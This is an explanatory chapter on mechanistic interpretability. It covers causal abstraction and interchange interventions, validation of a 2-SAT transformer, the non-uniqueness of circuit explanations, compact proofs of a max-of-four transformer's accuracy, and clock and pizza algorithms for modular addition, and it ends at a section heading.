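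Suppose one network has two hidden activations, p = a + b and q = c, and outputs p + q. Copying p from the source gives 30 + 4 = 34, as in the program, and the network and the program also agree for every other pair of inputs. A second network has p = b + c and q = a. It also outputs p + q, so it gives the right sum when nothing is copied. But copying p from the source gives 50 + 2 = 52 and copying q gives 10 + 7 = 17, while the program gives 34. No alignment with these two activations can work, because the program's answer after the swap depends on c, and the values of b + c and a do not determine c.

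Interchange accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network and the program give the same output. If all inputs are random single digits, the second network scores 6.7 percent when p stands for s and 10 percent when q stands for s, although its ordinary accuracy is 100 percent. The measure can distinguish networks that give the same outputs on every input.

The score for how well a network matches a program is usually an average over sampled pairs of inputs, so it shares the weakness of an average faithfulness score. Geiger and colleagues mention an earlier definition that uses the largest error instead, which is the form a certified bound needs. In a small enough domain, a computer can try every swap. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand that takes two pairs of shapes and outputs "true" if both pairs match or neither does. With three possible shapes, there are 81 inputs.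 A swap that sets both intermediate results uses a base and two sources, which gives 81³, or 531,441, combinations. Their code checks all the swaps, and the network and program agree on every one. This is a proof by exhaustion, but it takes far more runs than testing the 81 inputs.

### Variables spread over many activations

In a trained network, variables usually share activations. If one activation holds p + q and another holds p − q, swapping either one changes both p and q. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, an invertible function that converts the activation vector to new coordinates. They swap a coordinate and then map the vector back.

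Distributed alignment search finds such a map by training. It usually restricts the map to a rotation, which it adjusts until the network's outputs after swaps match the program's, while the network's own weights stay fixed. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, credits the method with making interchange interventions practical for large language models. *Position* (2026) describes how one team applied it to Alpaca, which has 7 billion weights, and found alignments with programs that use two true-or-false variables. But matches are often incomplete. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) reports that programs that compute a partial sum only partly match GPT-2 small when it adds three numbers.

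### A transformer that solves logic puzzles

*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) describes a whole trained network as a program and tests each step. The network solves 2-SAT, which means deciding whether a list of two-term clauses, such as "a or b" and "b or not c", can all be satisfied by some choice of true and false for the variables. Making b true satisfies both of those clauses. No choice of values satisfies all four of "a or b", "a or not b", "not a or b" and "not a or not b", because every choice breaks one of them.

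All the formulas had ten clauses and at most five variables, so each had at most 32 possible assignments of true and false. The team trained a two-layer transformer on 1.2 million random formulas, half of them satisfiable. The network had one attention head in the first layer, four in the second, and 512 hidden units in each MLP. It classified 99.76 percent of new formulas correctly.

The extracted program has three steps:

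1. Parse the formula. In the first layer, the second term of each clause attends mainly to itself and to the term before it, so this layer collects each clause in one place.
2. Try out assignments. Only 34 of the second layer's 512 hidden units have a noticeable effect on the answer, and all of them push it towards "satisfiable". Each tends to be active when particular assignments satisfy the formula.
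3. Answer "satisfiable" if any of these units is active.

The network has thus learned something close to brute force, which is feasible with 32 assignments. The team described the units in step 2 in two ways. The simpler description lists some assignments for each unit and treats the unit as active if any of them satisfies the formula. This is not quite right, because a satisfying assignment lowers the activation of some units. The second description therefore uses decision trees, which can express any combination of assignments.

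### Four tests for each step

To test the program, Palumbo and colleagues adapted abstract interpretation, a technique for analysing ordinary software. Abstract interpretation replaces exact values with simpler descriptions, such as the intervals that verifiers use to bound a network's output. The adapted method needs a function α that translates activations into the program's symbols and a function γ that does the reverse. For the parsing step, α turns activation vectors into a list of clauses, and γ turns a list of clauses into typical activation vectors for them.

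Four axioms then compare program and network at every step. Each must hold with probability at least 1 − ε for a random formula:

- Prefix equivalence: running the network up to this step and translating with α gives the same symbols as running the program up to this step.
- Component equivalence: the same holds if the program runs only this step, starting from the network's translated activations.
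- Prefix replaceability: the network's final answer stays the same if the program runs up to this step, γ translates the result, and the network finishes the job.
- Component replaceability: the answer stays the same if the program replaces only this step.

The prefix tests matter because errors can build up across steps. A program whose steps are each slightly wrong could pass the component tests and still produce a result far from the network's.

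These are the values of ε for the prefix tests of the first two steps:

| Step | Symbols differ | Network's answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | 0.004% | 4.2% |
| Trying assignments, simple description | 31% | 0.29% |
| Trying assignments, decision trees | 18% | 1.3% |

The component tests gave the same values for these two steps. The last step alone had an ε of 0.43 percent.

These numbers are the upper ends of 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from test formulas, so none of them is a proof about the network. Eighty thousand tests without a failure give the parsing figure, since 1 − 0.05^(1/80,000) is about 0.0000374. More than 10^18 formulas fit the format, and the figures apply only to formulas drawn in the same random way as the test formulas. The team used an automatic solver to check how the unit descriptions handle all 2-SAT formulas, but this checked the program, not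 the network.

The simple description preserves the final answer better than the decision trees do, but it predicts the units' states much worse. A researcher who tested only outputs would therefore have preferred the description that is less accurate about the mechanism. The failure rates of 18 and 31 percent are less bad than they look, because a mistake about any one of the 34 units counts as a failure. If mistakes were independent, an error rate of 0.6 percent per unit would produce the 18 percent failure rate.

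A more worrying detail is that γ sets active units to 2, although the program treats a unit as active if its activation exceeds 0.5. Without this amplification, replacing the first two steps could change up to 25 percent of answers with the decision trees and 13.5 percent with the simple description. The network's answer evidently depends on how strongly the units are active, which the program's true-or-false variables leave out.

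Palumbo and colleagues point out that interchange accuracy does not compare internal states directly, whereas their equivalence tests do. Their replaceability tests are also more demanding because γ has to rebuild the network's state from the program's symbols. An interchange intervention leaves the rest of the base input's activations in place, and those may contribute to the output.

### How many programs fit

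A perfect match would mean little if many different programs achieved it, and the three-number program already has this problem. In a layer where the activations are still the inputs a, b and c, a rotation can produce new coordinates proportional to a + b, a − b and c. Replacing the first coordinate's value for (2, 3, 4) with its value for (10, 20, 30) changes the activations to 14.5, 15.5 and 4. These add up to 34, matching the program's output under the same swap. If the later layers add up the three activations, every swap will succeed, even though this layer has not yet added anything. Programs that start with b + c or a + c pass equally well.

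*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counts the explanations that fit very small trained networks. Its main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler operations, such as "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a".

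The team first ran every subset of the network's parts as a separate network and found 85 subsets, or circuits, that computed XOR perfectly. The team then looked for ways to read each unit in a circuit as a logic gate. These readings are ambiguous because someone has to decide which activations count as 1. Suppose a unit adds two inputs that are each 0 or 1, so its output is 0, 1 or 2. The unit computes OR if every value above 0 counts as 1, but AND if only 2 does. Later units rule out some readings, but an average of 536 consistent interpretations remained for each circuit, or 45,543 in total.

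The team also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate programs and testing where in the network each could be implemented. It found 159 alignments with 100 percent interchange accuracy, including some for each program. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one.

Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments from 8 to 3,700. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but the decline stopped being statistically significant after four gates.

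These networks compute functions of two bits, so an explanation has to fit only four cases, apart from some noise in the inputs. Richer tasks should rule out more explanations, as the result for several gates suggests, but many may remain. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) examines whether such explanations are unique in pretrained language models from three families. The study takes a group of neurons that would normally be reported as the explanation of an answer and tests every subset of it. Alternative explanations were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. Uniqueness may therefore depend on the prompt, which complicates any account meant to cover a whole domain.

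### When the map supplies the algorithm

Alignment maps raise a further difficulty. If a map may be any invertible function, it can do the program's work itself. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that any algorithm is then an abstraction of any network, for swaps between real inputs, under five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
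- Different inputs always give different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation vector that would produce it.
- The order of the algorithm's steps can fit the order of the layers.
- The network solves the task.

Most of these conditions are mild. The result holds because the map can act as a lookup table. Every input has its own activation vector, so the map can give each vector whatever coordinates the algorithm requires. A swap may then produce a combination of coordinates that no real input has. The map can send this combination back to any unused activation vector, including one that makes the network produce the same output as the algorithm.

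The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that cannot do the task. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of open language models, on the same kind of name-completion task as the GPT-2 circuit. The algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the first or the second name was the giver. Only the models with 160 and 410 million weights had learned the task, but a flexible map aligned the algorithm perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size. The map also aligned the algorithm, less accurately, with the trained models of 31 and 70 million weights. It had supplied the computation these networks lacked, much as a flexible probe can learn a task largely by itself.

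One encouraging result was that interchange accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. The map had apparently learned facts about particular names rather than a general variable. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, so testing a learned map on new kinds of input can expose some false matches.

### Restricting the map

The obvious response is to allow only simple maps, such as linear ones. In the Pythia experiments, the accuracy of linear maps followed the model's own ability much more closely than the accuracy of flexible maps did. Sutter and colleagues suggest using linear maps when there is reason to think the network stores the relevant information linearly, but they give no general rule for choosing a map.

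Geiger and colleagues worry that a linear restriction could rule out real structure. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that small recurrent networks do use clearly non-linear representations, but that no example was known in a pretrained large language model. The restriction therefore looks reasonable for now, but it is still an assumption about the network.

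It is also not strict enough. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, November 2026) showed that linear maps can connect two unrelated directions in a network and make them look like one variable. Suppose an activation g is −1 for sentences about a man and 1 for sentences about a woman, and the network never uses g to choose a verb. Another activation, n, is −1 for singular subjects and makes the next verb plural when it is positive.

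A linear map can use the coordinates g and w = n − g. For "the man", w is −1 − (−1) = 0. If g is changed to 1 and w stays at 0, the inverse map sets n = w + g = 1. The verb becomes plural, as if the network followed a rule that women take plural verbs. Sutter and colleagues found such a map in a Pythia model with a billion weights. They also proved that parasite features can exist under rotations, though the conditions are stricter.

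Their second example is more plausible than the grammatical rule. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens, and researchers had proposed in an interpretability benchmark that language models have a "carry" variable too. Rotations alone had failed to find it in Llama 3.1 8B, but a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates found a feature that controlled the tens digit when swapped. When the team removed those two dimensions from the residual stream, accuracy on two-digit sums fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, compared with an average of 99.12 percent after removing two random dimensions. This is strong evidence that the model does not normally rely on that feature to carry, but it is not conclusive because, as the team acknowledges, other parts of a model can compensate for a removed component.

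### More tests, or more than one answer

Another reply is to require an explanation to pass more tests than swaps, such as removing the supposed variable or trying unfamiliar inputs. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should account for all of the network's states, including those it leaves out. In the XOR experiments, alignments could leave out units without any justification. These requirements are sensible, but each rules out only particular kinds of false match, and none guarantees that a single explanation will remain.

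More swaps would also not show where in the network each program variable is represented. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) observes that even exact agreement under corresponding interventions does not determine this. The alignment has to specify those locations, and it needs separate support.

*Position* asks authors to state the assumptions behind their causal claims. For causal abstraction, these include the assumption that the correspondence between network and program survives the interventions. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) uses a different assumption to avoid guessing a program. It assumes that many low-level variables play similar roles, so that a few hidden factors can summarise them. Under this assumption, an existing algorithm provably identifies a causal model that is an abstraction of the system. The proof is useful for a given network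 only to the extent that the assumption holds there. The paper's tests used simulated systems and a network that does arithmetic.

Researchers can also accept several explanations. Méloux and colleagues compare the situation to classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate in two ways that posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) likewise treats alignments as non-unique and compares circuits through simplified versions of their representations.

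Having several valid accounts of a network is harmless for claims about its outputs. If one program is proved to stay within 0.1 of the network over some domain and another within 0.2, the two programs differ by at most 0.3 on that domain, and an engineer can use whichever is easier to read. The choice of account does matter for claims about components. If one valid account treats a group of neurons as the carry and another treats it as irrelevant, an engineer cannot safely trace a requirement to those neurons or predict what will happen when someone edits them.

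## Proving a small transformer's accuracy from its mechanism

The tests of the logic-puzzle transformer produced only estimates. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, were the first to turn a reverse-engineered mechanism into a proof about a trained transformer. They asked whether anyone can reason about a network's behaviour with less computation than running it on every input would take. Because this question is basic, they chose the simplest setting they could.

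### Finding the largest of four numbers

The network receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63, each as one token, and should output the largest. There are 64^4 (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, few enough to run the network on all of them, so the team could compare every proved bound with the true accuracy.

The transformer has one layer with a single attention head and no MLP. Its residual stream holds 32 numbers per token, and it has about 8,300 weights. The team trained it 151 times from different random starting points, each time on 384,000 random sequences, which is less than 2.5 percent of the possible inputs. On average, the trained networks answered 99.92 percent of all inputs correctly.

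Without an MLP, the network's 64 output scores, one for each possible answer, are a simple sum:

scores = α₁·copy(t₁) + α₂·copy(t₂) + α₃·copy(t₃) + α₄·copy(t₄) + direct(t₄)

Here t₁ to t₄ are the input numbers. The formula has three parts:

- The attention part sets α₁ to α₄, the proportions in which the last position attends to the four numbers.
- The copying part, copy(t), is what the number t adds to the scores if it gets all the attention.
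- The direct path, direct(t₄), is what the last number adds without passing through the attention head.

Multiplying the weight matrices together turns each part into a table with 64 rows and 64 columns, plus small corrections for position. The team found the mechanism in these tables. The attention a number gets depends almost entirely on its size. Each increase of 1 in the number raises its attention score by 1.236 on average. Attention is proportional to e raised to that score, so it grows by a factor of e^1.236, or about 3.44. Attention to a number then raises that number's output score by about 21.7 points more than the average alternative's.

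For the input (12, 50, 47, 30), the number 50 gets 3.44^3, or about 41, times as much attention as 47, and vastly more than the other two. About 98 percent of the attention goes to 50, so the network outputs 50. The values in the direct path are only about 2.5 in size, so they seldom change the answer.

Inputs are harder when other numbers are close to the largest. In (49, 50, 49, 49), the number 50 gets only 3.44/(3.44 + 3), or 53 percent, of the attention. With average copying strength, it leads 49 by about 1.5 points, which the direct path could cancel. Copying also becomes unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only one input in 7,000 consists entirely of such numbers.

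### A bound that holds for every network

Each of the team's proofs combines a calculation with a written argument. The calculation, C, takes a network's weights and returns a number. The written argument shows that

C(M) ≤ accuracy of M

for every network M of this design, whatever its weights. Running C on one trained network then gives a proved lower limit on that network's accuracy. The length of the proof is roughly the number of operations in that run.

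Some choices of C satisfy the inequality trivially. A procedure that always returns 0 takes almost no computation but gives no information about the network's accuracy. Running the network on all 16.8 million inputs and counting the correct answers gives the exact accuracy but takes the most computation. The team tried 102 versions of C in search of a better tradeoff between computation and the tightness of the bound.

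The explanation of the mechanism helps people choose C, because it suggests which quantities to compute exactly and which to bound roughly. The mechanism does not appear in the inequality, so C would still have returned a valid bound if the team had misread the network, though probably one close to zero.

C must assume the worst possible value for whatever it treats roughly, which Gross and colleagues call "pessimal ablation". Ordinary patching is not enough, because a part's real values may reduce accuracy more than the values that replace them. Suppose the explained parts of the network put the right answer 5 points ahead of a rival, and the unexplained parts can change that lead by at most 3 points. The right answer then leads by at least 2, so the input counts as correct. If the unexplained parts could change the lead by 6 points, C would have to count the input as wrong, even if the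 actual change were almost always below 1.

### The cubic proof

The team estimates that the brute-force proof takes about 2^47 operations. The cubic proof takes about 2^25 and still certifies an average accuracy of 95.3 percent. It saves work by checking only pure sequences, which contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other.

For the input (12, 50, 47, 30), the relevant pure sequences are (12, 50, 12, 30) and (47, 50, 47, 30). If the network gets both right, it must also get the mixed input right.

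To see why, pick one wrong answer. Let w be e raised to a number's attention score, and let v be how many points copying that number would give the wrong answer relative to the right one. A negative v favours the right answer. The attention head as a whole then favours the wrong answer by the weighted average

s = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃ + w₄v₄) / (w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄).

The direct path adds the same amount for all three inputs, because they share their last number. The proof therefore only has to compare their values of s. Here are some invented values, with much smaller differences in attention than in the real network:

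| Number | w | v |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (largest) | 6 | −4 |
| 30 (last) | 1 | 0 |
| 12 | 1 | 8 |
| 47 | 2 | 1 |

The mixed input has s = (−24 + 0 + 8 + 2)/10 = −1.4. This lies between the values for the pure inputs, which are −8/9 (about −0.9) with two 12s and −20/11 (about −1.8) with two 47s.

One pure sequence always has an average at or above the mixed input's, and the other has one at or below it. If we subtract the mixed input's average, s, from every v, a sequence's weighted sum becomes positive when its average is above s, negative when it is below, and zero for the mixed input. Let r be the part of the mixed input's sum that comes from 50 and 30, p the part from 12, and q the part from 47, so that r + p + q = 0. The sums for the pure sequences are r + 2p and r + 2q. These add up to 2(r + p + q), which is zero, so one is at least zero and the other at most zero. In the example, they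 are 4.6 and −4.6.

The team calls this property convexity. Its full proof also handles longer inputs by replacing numbers one pair at a time, and accounts for the small effects of position by setting them to their worst values.

There are at most 64^3, or 262,144, combinations of a largest, a last and one other number, and the proof only has to consider how many times the other number occurs in each. The work therefore grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, and making the input longer adds little work. The team also trained networks to find the largest of 5, 10 and 20 numbers, and the cubic proof certified accuracies of 94.1, 91.4 and 88.4 percent for them in under two minutes. Brute force would take about 2^148 operations for 20 numbers, about 2^70 times as many as training GPT-3 took.

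The bound falls below the true accuracy partly because when the network fails on one pure sequence, the proof can't count many mixed sequences as correct. For example, if the network fails on (49, 50, 49, 30), the proof must also treat (12, 50, 49, 30) as wrong, even though 50 has less competition there and the network may well get it right.

### Proofs that consider two numbers at a time

The sub-cubic proofs rely on more of the mechanism to avoid going through combinations of three numbers. A number 10 below the largest gets about 230,000 times less attention, so its exact value hardly matters. These proofs therefore group all sufficiently small numbers together and assume the worst copying behaviour of any number in the group.

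They also bound different parts of the network separately. This loosens the overall bound when the worst cases for two parts require different inputs and so cannot occur together. The "mean+diff" trick recovers some of the lost tightness.

Suppose we want the smallest possible value of f(x, y) + g(y, z), but checking every combination of x, y and z is too expensive. Both parts depend on y, which might be the largest number in the input. To keep the example small, let x make no difference:

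| y | f | g, depending on z |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 or 11 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 or 1 |

The smallest total is 10 for either value of y. Adding the smallest f to the smallest g gives 0, because the smallest f occurs at y = 1 and the smallest g at y = 2. We can fix this by moving the average of g for each y, which is 10.5 for y = 1 and 0.5 for y = 2, from g to f. Then f is 10.5 for both values of y, and what remains of g is either −0.5 or 0.5. The separate minimums now add up to 10.5 − 0.5 = 10, the true minimum.

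The trick is valid for any f and g, but it helps most when g depends strongly on y and only weakly on z. The team knew from the mechanism which parts of the network barely vary with which numbers. These are the average results for some of the strategies:

| Proof | Operations | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic, with mean+diff | 2^21 | 70.2% |
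| Sub-cubic, without mean+diff | 2^21 | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, attention table simplified to its main pattern | 2^22 | 67.5% |
| Sub-cubic, attention and direct-path tables never multiplied out | 2^21 | 28.3% |

On this task, the sub-cubic proofs are a poor trade-off. They take about a sixteenth as many operations as the cubic proof, which was already fast, but their accuracy bounds are at least 25 percentage points lower. But the reduction in computation grows with the vocabulary. For ten numbers between 0 and 127, the cubic proof took about 2^31 operations and gave a bound of 88.2 percent, while the best of the listed sub-cubic proofs took about 2^24 and gave a bound of 62.2 percent.

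### Small errors that add up

The main obstacle to shorter proofs is error without any known structure. The attention table, for example, is the product of four matrices. The dominant pattern in this product is to attend to larger numbers, and it is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest pattern.

The multiplication takes up much of the computation in a short proof, so the team tried to avoid it. They split each of the four matrices into a main pattern and a small remainder, then bounded the effect of the remainders. The resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy bound worthless.

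As a simplified example, suppose a sum contains 32 errors, each either 0.1 or −0.1. If they all have the same sign, the total has size 3.2. If the signs are random, its size is typically about 0.1·√32, or 0.57, which is 5.7 times smaller. Multiplying four matrices of width 32 involves three rounds of such sums, so a proof that assumes the worst case in each round could overestimate the error by a factor of 5.7^3, or about 180. With a width of 4,096 and ten rounds, the factor would be 64^10, or about 10^18.

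A proof cannot assume that the signs are random, because the weights are fixed numbers. It has to show that their errors do not line up. For this network, multiplying out the matrices shows this but does not explain why it is true. The matrices also cannot be multiplied out when the nonlinearity of an MLP stands between them. Gross and colleagues speculate that in many networks there is no short, readable reason why such errors fail to build up. They suggest that researchers may have to settle for guarantees about typical cases instead of worst cases.

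### What the bound certifies

The 95.3 percent figure is a weak estimate of accuracy. Testing 10,000 random inputs would typically turn up about eight errors, enough to conclude with 95 percent confidence that the network is more than 99.8 percent accurate. But the cubic proof identifies groups of inputs on which the network is always right, which sampling cannot do. These groups are spread across the whole domain, whereas a verifier's proof about an image classifier usually covers only small changes to one photograph.

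Gross and colleagues point out that bounds on separate groups of inputs also yield a bound for any other distribution of inputs, including one that an adversary chooses. That bound could be much lower. If an adversary uses only the 4.7 percent of inputs that the proof does not certify, the guaranteed accuracy is zero, although the network gets about 98 percent of them right.

The bound certifies the network's accuracy but does not show that the mechanistic explanation is unique or complete. A network with a different mechanism could receive the same bound. The cubic proof also uses every entry of the copying table without explaining how a residual stream of 32 numbers can copy 64 different tokens. The team could not shorten this part of the proof much, and links that failure to its incomplete understanding of how the copying works.

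The team measures how much a proof leaves unexplained by counting the numbers it must take from the network as given. Brute force needs a score for each of 64 answers on each of 16.8 million inputs, or about 2^30 numbers. The cubic proof needs about 2^14, roughly the number of entries in the three tables, and the sub-cubic proofs need 2^12 or 2^13. Shorter proofs thus tend to use more understanding of the network, but they also give worse bounds because every simplification loses some detail.

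Comparing proofs of the same kind removes much of this conflict. Networks whose attention tables were closer to a single pattern got tighter bounds from proofs that rely on that pattern. In the clearest case, this closeness accounted for 41 percent of the variation in tightness between networks. The team therefore proposes grading explanations by the length and tightness of their proofs. This is stricter than using an average faithfulness score, but a low grade is ambiguous because the explanation may be wrong, or it may be right about everything important and leave harmless errors that nobody can bound without a lot of computation.

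The paper presents its general proofs as ordinary mathematics for human readers, so a proof checker cannot yet check them. The proofs also ignore rounding, which the team left for later and expects existing methods to handle.

### Can AI write the proofs?

Jason Gross devised the proof strategies and wrote up the formal proofs, but such work is quickly becoming less laborious. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, the compact-proofs paper's first two authors, also co-authored this work, a collaboration with the company Theorem. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the proofs run to 180 million lines.

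The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a program many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that Anthropic restated the expected outcomes of these tests as theorems. For 239 entry points, Claude proved that the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion, on every input under 64 MB. The proof checker Rocq accepted the proofs, and the work took a few weeks. The guarantee applies to a simplified model of a Linux computer that runs one thread at a time, and it does not rule out other kinds of bug.

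This step extends the result from tested inputs to all inputs, as a formal account of a network requires. Language models suit the work even if they make things up, because the proof checker rejects an invalid proof and forces the model to try again (Kleppmann, 2025, *Prediction*).

Much of this should carry over to networks. An AI system could translate the written arguments into a form that a proof checker can verify, handle the rounding, and try far more than 102 strategies. Each attempt would also get a clear score, because a valid C is better when its bound is higher and its calculation is shorter.

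Knowing what to prove is a harder problem. "It never crashes" is a useful statement about almost any library, and the fuzz tests already specified what to check. But a neural network rarely crashes, and people want to know whether its answers are right. One line defines the right answer for the largest-number network, but nobody has such a definition for most uses of a language model.

Even for software, specifications still take human work. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof in Lean, but the proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor, which people have to trust. A human guided the agent that wrote the specifications. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue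 that as proofs become easier to produce, specifying and modelling the system becomes the bottleneck. They work for a company that sells verification, but the Signal project supports their view.

Software also has a structure that a proof can follow. Programmers divide a library into functions with particular jobs, and if a program never reads past the end of a list, usually somebody wrote a check to prevent it. Nobody designs a trained network's weights this way. An AI system might find structure that Gross and colleagues treated as noise, which could make the proofs shorter and their bounds tighter. But if the errors in a network stay small only because they happen to cancel, there may be no proof much shorter than the calculation that confirms they cancel, however good the prover is.

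## Modular addition and the layer that stayed unexplained

The transformer that finds the largest of four numbers has no MLP, which made proofs about it much easier. The best-known reverse-engineered network with an MLP performs modular addition, which means it adds two numbers and keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number p. A clock does this with p = 12, so that 10 + 3 is 1. In 2023, researchers published what looked like a complete account of such a network, but for the MLP they described only its outputs. Almost two years later, another team explained how an MLP can produce those outputs.

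### Adding numbers by adding angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. It had four attention heads and 512 neurons in its MLP, and it saw 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs during training. The team found that the network places each number a on a circle, at the angle 2πka/p. The whole number k is the frequency, or how many times the numbers from 0 to p wind around the circle. Adding the angles of a and b gives the angle of their sum, and going past a full turn takes care of the remainder. The score for a possible answer c is

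cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p),

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the correct answer is 2. These are the scores for two frequencies:

| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
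| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With k = 1 alone, the right answer scores only 0.38 higher than the next-best answer. Adding the second frequency raises that margin to 1.60, because the two waves are both high only at c = 2. The network trained on addition modulo 113 used five frequencies.

To get the cosine of a sum, the network needs products:

cos(x + y) = cos x·cos y − sin x·sin y

The evidence that it computes them was strong. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95 percent of the variance in the network's scores. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores made its performance much worse, while removing everything else reduced the loss (the error that training minimises) by 70 percent. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with products of sines and cosines at one frequency explained more than 85 percent of the variance in activation. Replacing those neurons with their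 formulas raised the loss by only 3 percent.

But a ReLU does not multiply. Nanda and colleagues obtained the formulas by running the network on all pairs and fitting curves to the results. The formulas describe the MLP's outputs well but do not explain why the MLP produces them. Proving that the formulas hold would require running the MLP on every pair again, so a proof of this part of the account would be no shorter than testing every input.

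### Clocks and pizzas

Attention can multiply because the proportions it computes and the content it moves both depend on the input. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) fixed the proportions so that attention could only add. Networks still learned the task perfectly, but they used a different algorithm. The team called the earlier algorithm the clock and the new one the pizza.

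A pizza network takes the midpoint between two numbers on the circle. Four pairs add up to 2 modulo 7, and with k = 1 their midpoints are:

| Pair | Direction from the centre | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 51° | 1.00 |
| 0 and 2 | 51° | 0.62 |
| 4 and 5 | 231° | 0.90 |
| 3 and 6 | 231° | 0.22 |

All four midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Doubling either direction gives 103° (after subtracting a full turn from 463°), which is the position of the number 2 on the circle. Each answer therefore has two opposite slices of the pizza, and the network has to find out which slices the midpoint is in. The score is

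|cos(πk(a − b)/p)|·cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

The first factor, the midpoint's distance from the centre, makes the pizza unreliable for numbers on nearly opposite sides of the circle, such as 3 and 6. Using several circles helps, since numbers that are opposite on one circle may be close together on another. One pizza network was 32.8 percent accurate with its main circle alone and 91.4 percent with three. A clock network was 100 percent accurate with three.

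Zhong and colleagues then mixed fixed and ordinary attention in different proportions. Networks with mostly fixed attention tended to learn the pizza algorithm, and those with mostly ordinary attention the clock. In wider networks, the switch to the clock required a larger share of ordinary attention. So the task and training data do not determine which algorithm a network learns, even when every network answers every question correctly. Many networks learned neither algorithm. Only 34 percent of the perfectly accurate one-layer transformers placed the numbers on circles, and only 6 to 12 percent of those with two to four layers did. The others arranged them in lines or more complicated curves, which the team left for future work.

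A good fit can also point to the wrong algorithm. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that each of the two formulas explains 81 percent of the variance in artificial scores generated from the other. Zhong and colleagues used a more specific test, measuring how much the score of the right answer varies among pairs with the same difference a − b, compared with its variation over all pairs. This ratio should be low in a pizza network, because the difference sets the midpoint's distance from the centre. It was 0.17 for their typical pizza network and 0.85 for their typical clock network.

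### Neurons as sample points

The pizza algorithm also does not explain how the network doubles the angle of the midpoint. For one circle in one network, Zhong and colleagues wrote out all 44 ReLU terms that do this and plotted their combined output, which closely followed a cosine at twice the original frequency. The list is exact, but it does not explain why the terms add up to a cosine.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues found the reason in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (2024). They studied a network that adds modulo 59 with fixed attention, 512 neurons and four main frequencies. Nearly every neuron works mainly at one frequency and has a phase φ, an angle that determines which midpoint directions activate it. Let u be the direction of the midpoint and v the angle of a possible answer c. Apart from scaling, the neuron computes ReLU(cos(u + φ)), which is multiplied by the weight cos(v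 + 2φ) and added to the score of c. The output phase is twice the input phase, and the neurons' phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle.

Adding up many such neurons is like estimating the area under a curve with thin rectangles. Each neuron supplies the height of one rectangle. The exact area, over a full turn of φ, is

∫ ReLU(cos(u + φ))·cos(v + 2φ) dφ = (2/3)·cos(2u − v).

Since 2u is the angle of a + b, this is the required score. To see why the formula holds, substitute θ = u + φ, which turns the second cosine into cos(2θ − (2u − v)). This equals

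cos 2θ·cos(2u − v) + sin 2θ·sin(2u − v).

The sine term integrates to zero because ReLU(cos θ) is the same for θ and −θ, so the two halves cancel. The remaining term is cos(2u − v) times the integral of ReLU(cos θ)·cos 2θ, which equals 2/3.

Even five neurons with evenly spaced phases approximate the integral fairly well. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, only three of them are active. They give the correct answer, 2, a score of 0.71, compared with 0.67 from the integral. They give the next-best answer 0.45.

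### A bound without a list of inputs

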